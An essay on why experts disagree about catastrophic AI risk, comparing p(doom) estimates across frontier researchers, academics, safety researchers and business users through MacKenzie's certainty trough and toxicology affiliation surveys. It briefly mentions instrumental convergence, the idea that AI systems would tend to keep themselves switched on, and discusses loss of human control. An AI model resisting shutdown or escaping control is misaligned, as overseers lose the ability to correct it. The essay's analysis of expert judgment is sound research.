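# How professional closeness to AI systems shapes experts' judgments of catastrophic risk

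## Who counts as close to AI, and what are they asked to judge?

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) have published estimates of the chance that it will cause a global catastrophe, ranging from almost zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. Both men have long technical careers. Yampolskiy teaches computer science at the University of Louisville and studies the safety and security of AI. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's systems. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. Their views have stayed much the same. Yampolskiy gave a figure of 99.9% within the next hundred years in 2024, according to Business Insider,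 and LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

Many other estimates fall between these two. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host reckons that engineers who build the leading systems mostly put the risk between 1% and 20%.

The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning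 as a "doom loop", according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Hubinger's job could make his estimate more credible, because he works with systems the public has not seen, or less credible, because his employer may gain if people believe its products are powerful. How much weight each reason deserves depends first on what he and others are estimating.

### What the figures measure

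Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that it causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The informal term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society.

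The table gives some published figures, with the outcome and period each one covers. Several come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI. The collection leans toward worried experts because everyone in it signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

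| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Period or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | none given | Axios |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind, 2023 | about 20% | Krakovna's own death from AI | before 2100 | If Anyone Builds It |
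| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher, 2023 | 20% | most humans die | within 10 years of building powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity has irreversibly "messed up our future" | within 10 years of building powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction from badly made AI | within a year of roughly human-level AI | If Anyone Builds It |
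| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville, 2024 | 99.9% | AI wipes out humanity | within the next hundred years | Business Insider |

Christiano's two rows show how much the definition matters. For the same technology over the same ten years, Christiano's figure more than doubles when the outcome widens from mass death to a ruined future. Christiano kept to the wider sense in September 2026, warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). People could survive such a loss, but not the outcome Hubinger describes.

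The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much. Christiano and Legg both assume that someone builds very capable AI, and Hubinger does not. To compare their estimates, a reader has to multiply the chance of disaster given such AI by the chance that it is built. For example, someone who gives a 46% chance of disaster if powerful AI arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives in the period in question, has an overall figure of 23%, leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems. Estimates also depend on what people do about the danger, though this condition usually goes unstated. If Anyone Builds It objects to p(doom) for this reason. Two people may give the same high figure, one because she thinks the world cannot prevent the catastrophe and the other because he thinks it could but won't.

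The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock recommends making vague predictions precise by setting an objective measure and a deadline. He is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that does this for losses of different sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the project's forecasters, which are AI systems, put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The smaller losses are observable, so forecasts of them can be scored. But counting deaths and money would miss a permanent loss of control in which nobody died, so a low figure on this scale is compatible with a high p(doom) in Christiano's wider sense.

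### The groups

Studies of expert opinion usually sort people by workplace. Field offered respondents three main labels: academic researcher, industry engineer or researcher, and AI safety researcher. "Industry" puts together people in quite different positions, and the label leaves out those who assess AI without building it. Five groups serve better:

- Researchers at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are examples.
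- Engineers elsewhere in industry, who build products and infrastructure or adapt models that others have trained.
- Academics who study AI at universities.
- AI safety researchers, whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI, whether at a company, a university or a nonprofit.
- Business analysts in a broad sense: economists, executives, investors and insurers who judge AI as an investment, a cost or a liability.

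The groups overlap. Hubinger is both a frontier-company researcher and an AI safety researcher, and Yampolskiy is a safety researcher with a university post. Amodei is an executive, but he has far more access to new AI systems than a bank executive does. If a survey places each person in only one group, the choice of group can shift that group's average.

### Four kinds of closeness

Where experts work is a rough measure of their closeness to AI. Closeness can mean working directly with models, seeing unpublished results, having a financial or career stake in AI, or knowing the arguments about its risks. These often go together at a frontier company, but not always.

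An engineer who builds a customer-service product on a model rented from OpenAI works with the model every day and knows its failures well, but sees only what OpenAI has released. Someone can also have inside access without working on the models daily. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, so he can presumably see internal results, though he trains no models there.

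Coxon's case partly separates access from financial interest. He had done about three years of technical work at OpenAI and Anthropic when he left Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told the outlet that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still holds equity in OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is a clearer example. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk, according to Fortune (2026). Resigning gave him more freedom to speak without changing what he knew.

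A stake in AI can also favor low risk estimates. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that LeCun advises the public to ignore AI chief executives, who in his view have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. It also notes that his own company is building systems meant to overcome the limits he sees in today's models. That company has less to offer if those limits don't exist. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* usefully flags people who build or fund the systems in question, but the flag doesn't show whether their interest favors high or low estimates.

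Familiarity with the arguments is the easiest kind of closeness for an outsider to get. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who says he is not an expert, took up the arguments in 2026 after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the debate as a stack of layers, with the objections that first occur to people at the bottom, the standard replies above them, then the replies to those, and so on. One of his early objections was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks that until recently he was arguing from the bottom layer. He didn't need to train a model to do this reading. AI experts can also be unfamiliar with the arguments. Most of those Field surveyed had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with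 very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

Each kind of closeness informs a different part of the judgment. Through hands-on work and unpublished results, experts learn what AI systems can do and how often they misbehave. Whether misbehavior could end in extinction also depends on weapons, infrastructure and how governments respond, and a job at an AI company teaches little about those. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that Coxon can testify to what people at the companies think, but that there is less reason to credit those people with broad knowledge of how the world works. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to an engineer or academic who is confident that nothing will go wrong.

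### How high, and how sure

An estimate has a level, which is the figure itself, and a certainty, which is how little the person expects to change that figure after learning more.

Two people may both put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. One means "between 4% and 6%" and expects new evidence to change the estimate little. The other means "anywhere from 0.1% to 50%", which is consistent with a single estimate of 5%. Suppose this second person sees a 10% chance that a full investigation would raise the estimate to 50% and a 90% chance that it would lower it to 0.1%. The weighted average is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 5%. The two should disagree about whether to pay for the investigation, since only the second expects to learn much from it.

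When experts estimate p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, they are often very uncertain. Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment research at Anthropic, accepted a range between 10% and 90% in 2023. Hinton recently called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford reports. Inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), while outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash.

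Near the ends of the scale, level and certainty are no longer independent. Someone whose overall figure is 1% can allow at most a one-in-fifty chance that the figure will turn out to be 50% or more, because that chance alone contributes the whole 1%. Anyone who gives a very low or very high figure must therefore be fairly sure of it. LeCun and Yampolskiy are similarly certain even though their figures are at opposite ends of the scale. LeCun has also called any guess at p(doom) a wild one, which is hard to reconcile with having no worry at all.

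Several critics reject the numbers altogether. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure outside the frontier companies, argues that stating a probability implies expertise, when nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Both are right that a percentage from a company scientist can sound like a measurement. Their argument undermines certainty, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low, and it counts against a confident 0.1% as much as against a confident 90%. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough" also concerns doubt. He held that a technology's committed users have less of it than its makers.

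A group's estimate also depends on whether the survey reports the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) or the mean (their sum divided by the number of people). If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21.6%. If the last answer were 20% instead, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would fall to 7.6%. Since nobody can answer below zero and many answers are small, a few very high ones pull the mean well above what a typical member believes. Comparing one group's mean with another's median can therefore produce a gap that isn't there, and neither statistic measures how sure people are of their answers.

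### Evidence or position

If one group gives higher risk estimates than another on the same question and by the same statistic, one explanation is that its members have seen or understood something the others have not. Axios makes this case for the company researchers because they see models before the public does. The rival explanation is institutional position, meaning where experts work, who pays them, what their colleagues believe and what they stand to gain or lose. Critics quoted in the same article say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. LeCun similarly says that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push".

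Companies' interest in exaggerating AI risk is less clear than the critics suggest. LeCun himself calls talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If that is accurate, their published figures understate what they believe, and their jobs push them to play down the risk rather than exaggerate it.

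The two explanations can both be true, even of the same person, and they are hard to separate. A researcher may join a company because they already worry about AI, see internal results there that deepen the worry, and spend every day among colleagues who share it. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. His observation fits several explanations equally well. Senior staff probably see more of the evidence, but they have probably also spent longer among worried colleagues and hold more of the company's shares, and people who never shared the worry may have left before reaching a senior post.

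## What is the certainty trough, and does it hold?

Sociologists studied how closeness to a technology affects confidence in it long before anyone surveyed AI experts. The best-known answer is from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he proposed that confidence peaks at a middle distance, among people who depend on a technology and support it but did not produce the evidence that it works. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) contrasts this with the common expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most and the people who know nothing about it fear it. MacKenzie thought that expectation too simple and drew a curve to replace it.

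### The missile case

The curve's horizontal axis is a person's distance from where people produce knowledge about the technology, and its vertical axis is how uncertain the person is about that knowledge. The line starts fairly high on the left, dips in the middle and climbs to its highest point on the right. The dip is the trough, where people are least uncertain.

In the missile case, the dispute was over accuracy, which engineers state as the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. A slightly larger radius hardly matters when the target is a city, but it matters a great deal when the target is an enemy missile in a buried concrete silo. By a standard rule of thumb, halving the radius is as effective against a silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful. A government could plan to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground only if it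 trusted its own accuracy figures.

The left of the curve represents the makers of this knowledge, the guidance engineers and the analysts who turned test flights into accuracy figures. They believed in the missiles, but they knew how much judgment had gone into the figures. The trough represents the committed users, such as officers and officials who had tied their plans to the missiles and took the figures from the makers. The right represents people estranged from the missile program or loyal to a rival one.

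Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, wanted the United States to keep relying on bombers, the main alternative to missiles, and he made doubts about missile accuracy an issue in his campaign. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post on a seminar blog, uses him as its main example of the estranged critic. He had a fair point, since nobody had tested the missiles under anything like wartime conditions, but his support for bombers also gave him a reason to make it.

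MacKenzie based the curve, which has no units, on documents and interviews. Many of the people he interviewed worked under secrecy rules with harsh criminal penalties, as he recalled in *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (Schyfter and MacKenzie, 2018), so engineers may have kept their worst doubts to themselves. He also belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British group that opposes nuclear weapons, which could have biased the picture in the opposite direction by making him listen hardest for doubt. MacKenzie thought his fieldwork had instead pulled him toward the interviewees' view, because an interviewer has to learn to see the world as they do.

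### Why makers doubt and users don't

Missile makers' doubts about accuracy begin with the tests. No country has fired a nuclear missile at an enemy's silos, so engineers have to infer wartime accuracy from peacetime test flights. When a missile misses, they must decide whether the missile or the tracking instruments were at fault, and whether the flight should count. Then they must calculate what the result implies for a route that no missile has flown.

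The sociologist Harry Collins calls part of this difficulty the "experimenter's regress". Collins and Pinch explain in *The Golem at Large* that nobody can be sure a test was done properly without knowing the correct result, which is what the test was meant to find out. The people who run the tests have to settle such questions by judgment, and they remember doing so.

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, calls the outcome "insider uncertainty". He found it even among designers of nuclear bombs, whose work had become almost routine. They told him that their knowledge of the weapons depended more on human judgment than on hard facts or deductions from theory. MacKenzie added that they may have had specific reasons for stressing this. One possible reason is that the government has to keep employing experienced designers if the knowledge consists of their judgment. Makers can therefore gain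 from expressing doubt as well as confidence.

The doubts then get lost as people pass the results on. An engineer reports a figure along with the conditions under which it holds, someone summarizes the report and keeps only the figure, and a planner puts the figure into a plan. This can happen without anyone lying, because each reader is busy and mostly wants the number.

*Knowing Machines* includes a case from computing that fits this account. In the 1980s researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed a microchip called VIPER and set out to prove mathematically that its detailed design matched a formal specification of how it should behave. Such a proof does not show that the specification is right or that the factory will build the chip as designed. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip". A businessman put much of his limited capital into the technology.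 Sales disappointed him, computer scientists in Cambridge and Texas sharply criticized the claim of proof, and in 1990 he told his lawyers to sue. A buyer without technical training could hardly have learned from the press coverage what conditions the claim depended on.

Sometimes users lack a warning because it hasn't reached them yet. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a warehouse in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot missiles defending the area never launched because their radar system had failed to track the Scud. Investigators suspected a tiny error in how the software represented time. Specialists had already found the error and sent corrected software, but it arrived the day after the attack.

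Estranged critics usually see less of the evidence than makers do, but they have a motive to find what the summaries left out. Critics can have completely different aims. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's remark that people used the same uncertainty about accuracy to argue for bombers, for larger warheads, and for canceling the MX, a large American missile built to destroy silos. Supporters of larger warheads wanted more destructive power and many opponents of the MX wanted less, and they agreed only that the official figures were weak. A critic's doubt alone is therefore little evidence of whether the figures are wrong, though the details the critic finds may be strong evidence.

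### Collins: distance lends enchantment

Collins had already proposed a simpler idea in work from the 1980s that MacKenzie's chapter cites. He says that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment". People who are apart from someone they love remember the attractions and forget the faults. Similarly, science looks tidier to people who know it only through simplified accounts. On this view, certainty keeps rising with distance, and doubt does not return among the people furthest away.

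In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) call the scientists at the center of a dispute the "core-set". These are the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on the dispute, and there are often only about a dozen of them. Everyone else, including most scientists in the same field, sees the dispute from some distance.

Claims about the Patriot missile, also from the Gulf War, show enchantment wearing off. American and allied forces fired 159 Patriots at 47 Scuds. During the war, officials reported that Patriots had destroyed every Scud they engaged. According to Collins and Pinch, the claim then fell to 42 out of 45, then to 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then to 60% overall, and then to 25% "with confidence". By a congressional hearing in April 1992, it was one Scud in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel. The figures fell because government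 agencies examined them more and more carefully.

Collins and Pinch warn against misreading the low numbers, which include only the Scuds that investigators could be confident the Patriot had destroyed. The true number may have been higher. The investigators had mostly become less certain of success, not certain of failure.

The same case is awkward for MacKenzie if "makers" means the people who build a technology. Raytheon, which made the Patriot, was still claiming in 1992 that the missile had shot down most of the Scuds. A company's public statement is poor evidence of what its engineers think, but the careful knowledge about the Patriot's performance came from government investigators and outside critics, above all Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacKenzie's axis measures distance from the people who produce knowledge about a technology, who may not be the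 people who build it. AI companies have the same division. A researcher who trains a model may work close to one who tests its safeguards, but only the tester has firsthand evidence about the safeguards.

Collins and MacKenzie seem to disagree most about critics. MacKenzie puts the estranged critic at the point of greatest uncertainty. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins said that science looks either decisively perfect or decisively wrong from far away, so outsiders, including hostile ones, can be more certain than insiders. Postol was also certain, though he was not a distant observer. He believed he could prove that the Patriot was an almost complete failure.

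MacKenzie and Collins can both be right about the same people, because uncertainty can mean two things. In a made-up example, three people judge the claim that half of a missile's warheads will land within 200 meters of the target. An engineer gives it an 80% chance of being true, a war planner 99%, and a supporter of bombers 5%. If uncertainty means doubt about the claim, their doubts are 20%, 1% and 95%, which is MacKenzie's trough. If it means not knowing whether the claim is true or false, the engineer is the most uncertain, because 80% is the closest of the three figures to 50%. The planner and the bomber supporter are both nearly sure, in opposite directions, so certainty rises with distance, as Collins says.

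### Climate modelers

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen offers the most direct challenge to the trough. She studied the scientists behind general circulation models, which are computer simulations of the climate used to project the effects of greenhouse gases. For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), she interviewed modelers and the atmospheric scientists they deal with, and observed them at work.

Makers and users of climate models turned out to be hard to tell apart. A scientist may write the part of a model that represents clouds, take the ocean part from colleagues, and use the whole model to study rainfall. The models are also built in several places, so there is no single point from which to measure a scientist's distance.

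Lahsen's other finding is more damaging to MacKenzie's curve, which assumes that makers are the best judges of what they make. Lahsen concluded that modelers sometimes saw their models' shortcomings less clearly than some users did. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate modelers, reproduces some of the evidence. At the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, meteorologists who wanted to check the models complained of a "fortress mentality". One told Lahsen that the modelers had "built themselves into a shell into which external ideas do not enter". Some modelers joked about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite when its data disagreed with their model.

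Makers likely miss faults in their own models partly because they have invested years in them. In *Simulation and its Discontents*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle writes that simulations "demand immersion", and suggests that people who spend their days inside one may lose some of their critical distance from it. The meteorologists knew the simulation less well than the modelers did, but they had trained on observations of real weather, so they could notice when a simulated storm did not behave like a real one.

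The modelers have a case too. One reader of the blog post pointed out that people who joke about destroying inconvenient data are well aware of the uncertainty. Isaac Held, a prominent climate modeler, replied under the post that most of his colleagues spend the bulk of their time comparing models with observations and studying the differences. He wrote that some oversell their work and others are "even overly critical". In The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe says, much like one of MacKenzie's engineers, "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". Held and Hayhoe are not neutral, since they were describing their own profession, but the meteorologists who felt shut out weren't neutral either.

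Held also answered the blogger's charge that an American government report showed blind faith in models. The report had found that models and measurements disagreed about how fast the air high above the tropics was warming, and it favored measurement error as the explanation. Held replied that during El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, models, basic theory and measurements all agree on how warming changes with height. Nobody had adjusted the models to produce this pattern, and it was very hard to make them produce any other. Modelers therefore had an independent reason to suspect the measurements of the long-term trend. An outsider who sees only that an expert trusts a model over the data can't tell whether the expert is being stubborn or has a good reason.

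### What survives

The 2007 blog post argues that the curve's horizontal axis doesn't measure a single thing. People on the left and in the middle of the curve differ in how close they are to the evidence, while those at the right end differ in politics, including which branch of the military they serve in, whether they are running for president, and how they would win the Cold War. Goldwater, for example, was on the other side of an argument about nuclear weapons but was hardly remote from them, since he was a major general in the Air Force Reserve.

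The objection is correct, and asking about access to evidence and loyalty separately would fix the problem. A maker sees the evidence and wants the technology to succeed. A committed user also wants it to succeed but sees only summaries. A typical estranged critic sees summaries and wants it to fail, or at least wants an alternative to succeed. The curve has no single place for someone who has seen the evidence and turned against the program, because that person belongs at both ends. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, is roughly in that position.

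Evidence from other fields is suggestive but loose. *Mathematical models* (2024), an article on the authority of models in policy, calls them "both underexplored and overinterpreted" and describes a lasting imbalance between the people who develop models and those who use them. That fits the trough, but it is an argument rather than a measurement. A chemist commenting on the Climate Audit post told a story closer to Lahsen's. At talks on nanotechnology, the simulations and pictures were so impressive that the audience could forget nobody had built the device. Here the makers of the simulations captivated the audience, and perhaps some of them were captivated too.

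These corrections leave a narrower claim. People who rely on a technology, want it to work and learn about it from summaries will often be surer of it than the people who tested it. The missile and VIPER cases support this, and nothing in Lahsen's study contradicts it. The idea that makers are the best judges has less support, since makers may have more doubts than users and still overlook the most important fault.

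### What the theory predicts about AI

*Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) suggested that MacKenzie's account of how people test weapons might carry over to AI. A University College London survey has since applied the trough to AI experts, and MacKenzie is beginning research on AI models and agents, according to the University of Edinburgh. His account can carry over to AI, but only if we are careful about which claim people are judging.

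The central claim about missiles was that they were accurate. For AI there are at least two central claims, that a system is capable and that it is safe. Doubting that AI will become very capable is a reason to give a low estimate of catastrophic risk, while doubting that people can keep very capable AI under control is a reason to give a high one.

The table below multiplies the chance that AI becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe by the chance that control fails if it does. The figures are invented.

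| Person | AI becomes capable enough | Control fails if it does | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher at a frontier company | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| Business user | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Critic who thinks AI is overrated | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Critic who thinks AI is uncontrollable | 95% | 90% | about 86% |

The business user and the critic who thinks AI is overrated have the same p(doom), although they disagree about nearly everything else. Both critics distrust the companies, but their figures are far apart. If a survey recorded only p(doom), its results would group the business user with the first critic and would not show the distrust that the two critics share.

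Both kinds of critic exist in AI. LeCun, who has a rival approach to AI, is the nearest equivalent to a bomber advocate. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can control the systems that the companies hope to build. The trough places both men among the estranged. It predicts how certain experts are but not how high they put the risk, so it gives no reason to expect the wide gap between the two men's estimates.

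The missile program also differed from AI companies in its official position, which was that its product worked. Leaders of AI companies say in public that their product might cause a catastrophe, so a loyal supporter need not believe that the risk is low. A narrower claim, such as "the safeguards on this model are good enough to release it", would be a better test of the trough.

Beliefs about capability and beliefs about safety also affect the technology differently. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie observes that believing a technology will succeed can help it succeed, because the belief attracts inventors, investors and customers. His example is Moore's law, the forecast of steady growth in the number of components on a chip, which guided the investments that made it come true. Believing a technology is safe can instead make it more dangerous. Overconfidence in computerized systems seems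 to have been a major factor in accidents, and a healthy respect for the dangers can help prevent them. An AI system becomes less safe if business users are so sure of its safety that they stop checking its work. Likewise, a worried researcher may add precautions that lower the risk and so make a high estimate of it wrong.

The theory makes three predictions that a survey could test by asking everyone about the same claim. For example, a company might say that its newest model's safeguards will prevent any serious misuse for a year. The survey would ask people how likely this is to be true, and what lowest and highest probabilities they would find reasonable.

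- **Makers give the widest ranges.** The researchers who built and tested the safeguards know which tests failed and which results depended on a judgment call.
- **Business users give the narrowest ranges.** They have committed money or products to the model and know the tests mainly from the company's summary.
- **Estranged critics express the most doubt.** They give the claim the lowest chance of being true.

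MacKenzie's curve does not predict how wide the critics' ranges should be, because it does not distinguish doubting a claim from being unsure about it. Collins would expect narrow ranges, so his view would be weakened if critics turn out to be unsure as well as doubtful. If the makers' ranges are narrower than the customers', that would be evidence against the trough itself. Lahsen's study suggests adding a group, the outside engineers and testers who work closely with a model they did not build and may know of faults that its makers have missed.

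Which group looks more certain can depend on how a survey measures the width of people's ranges. A range from 40% to 60% is wider than one from 0.1% to 10% in percentage points (20 versus about 10), but narrower as a ratio, because its top is only 1.5 times its bottom, compared with 100 times for the other range. Groups that give low risk estimates will therefore look certain when width is measured in percentage points and uncertain when it is measured as a ratio. Comparing people with similar central estimates is safer.

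The predictions are also firmer for safeguards than for extinction, because people can test safeguards and some see the results before others do. There is no such test for extinction, and on the parts of a p(doom) estimate that go beyond how models behave, a frontier researcher may rely on secondhand summaries like everyone else.

Academics are the hardest group to place. A professor who trains small models to study how they learn is a maker of that knowledge, but relies on a company's own report for most information about its newest system. A colleague who rents a model to sort historical documents is a user, perhaps a committed one. Another may have spent a career on an approach to AI that lost its students and funding to neural networks, and so have something in common with the bomber advocates. Others want to examine the leading models closely but can't get access, much like the meteorologists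 in Colorado. Depending on how many of each a survey recruits, academics could on average be its most certain group or its most doubtful, and either result would be compatible with the trough.

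## In older technologies, did experts' risk judgments follow their employers?

Experts' risk judgments often followed their employers, at least in part. From 1988 on, researchers questioned experts on chemicals, nuclear waste, nanotechnology and genetically modified crops. In the chemical and nuclear surveys, university scientists generally saw more risk than industry scientists. Unlike MacKenzie, these researchers mostly asked everyone the same questions and counted the answers. Researchers speak of an affiliation effect when experts with similar training judge a risk differently depending on their employer. They found the differences harder to explain than to measure, because people with different employers seldom have the same training, daily work and values.

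### Measuring perceived risk

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed the standard method for studying how people judge risk. Participants rate the riskiness of a list of hazards and answer questions about each hazard's characteristics. Two groups of characteristics, dread and unfamiliarity, predict much of the variation in the ratings. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to do harm. Ratings rise with both, most strongly with dread. In one early comparison, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th.

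Results like this encouraged the view that experts judge risk from facts and everyone else from feelings. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a persistent critic, objected that the early comparison included only 15 experts, and that nobody is an expert on 30 different hazards. Sjöberg (1998) also argued in *Risk Perception* that most theories explain only a small or modest share of the differences in perceived risk, and that attitudes and moral values matter more than psychologists had believed.

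In 2001 the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the studies that compared how experts and the public judge risk. They found little good evidence of a difference, because the studies had not allowed for social and demographic differences between the two groups. For example, about 77% of the Canadian toxicologists surveyed by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues in *Intuitive Toxicology II* were men, and the women in the profession tended to give higher risk ratings than the men. Part of any gap between toxicologists and the public may therefore be due to the larger share of men among toxicologists.

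Some gaps between experts and the public are too large to be explained by sex or schooling. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) compared American toxicologists with the public in *Intuitive Toxicology*. In a shorter version with the same title, which Kraus published under the name Neil, they reported that fewer than a quarter of people in a national sample recognized that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer. Among the Canadian toxicologists, 83% gave the expert answer to a similar question. Toxicologists learn early in their training that a poison's effect depends on the dose, which seems a better explanation.

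### Toxicologists in three countries

The same American survey found the best-known affiliation effect. Its 170 respondents were members of the Society of Toxicology working in industry, universities and government. They were asked whether, if a study found evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. Industry toxicologists were less than half as likely to agree as the others.

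In 1993 the researchers repeated the question in Canada, where 150 of the national society's 490 members replied. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a 1994 British survey, to which 312 of 857 members replied. Both surveys also included a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

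| Country | Statement | Industry | University | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Canada | Animal reactions predict human ones | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Britain | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| Britain | Animal reactions predict human ones | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

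On the cancer statement, the gap between universities and industry was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Chance could explain either of the two later gaps, in Canada and Britain, on its own. The Canadian groups had at most 60 people each, so a gap there would have to reach about 18 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In Britain it would have to reach about 13. The effect is credible mainly because the gap was in the same direction in all three countries.

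Industry toxicologists in Canada trusted animal tests in general about as much as their colleagues did, and those in Britain trusted them more than academics did. But when the test had found cancer, industry toxicologists' agreement was 26 points lower in Canada and 22 points lower in Britain, while academics' agreement was 13 points lower in Canada and 2 points higher in Britain. Neil and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States. They called it an "affiliation bias" and described it as "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity", since the evidence could be read in more than one way.

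Self-interest is an obvious explanation, because a manufacturer can lose a product over a positive cancer test. But there is also a sound technical reason to doubt such tests, which is that laboratories give animals far larger doses than people normally meet, and a very high dose can cause tumors by damaging tissue in ways that a low dose would not. Among the British toxicologists, 85.5% agreed that animal studies overestimate the risk to humans for this sort of reason. Industry toxicologists had more experience of product testing, so they may have seen more false alarms. Government toxicologists in Britain, who had no products to sell, were also 15 percentage points less likely to agree with the cancer statement than with the general one.

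The surveys can't show which explanation is right, as Slovic and colleagues say in both the Canadian and British reports. Academics spent more time on research and less on assessing risks. In Britain, women made up 38.1% of the academics but only 22.9% of the industry toxicologists. For 27 of the 29 hazards, women were more likely than men to call the risk moderate or high.

But sex probably explains only a small part of the gap. If women were 30 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard a moderate or high risk, the difference of about 15 points in the share of women between universities and industry would produce a gap of less than 5 points in their risk judgments. The actual gap was over 15 points for six hazards.

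The six hazards were prescription drugs, nonprescription drugs, chemical pollution in the workplace, nuclear reactors, alcohol and suntanning. A chemical company has an obvious interest in how people see drugs and workplace chemicals, but little interest in how they see alcohol or suntanning, so the academics seem to have been more worried about health risks in general. Working in industry may make people less cautious, or cautious people may prefer universities. The second would be a selection effect, meaning that the difference existed before people joined either group.

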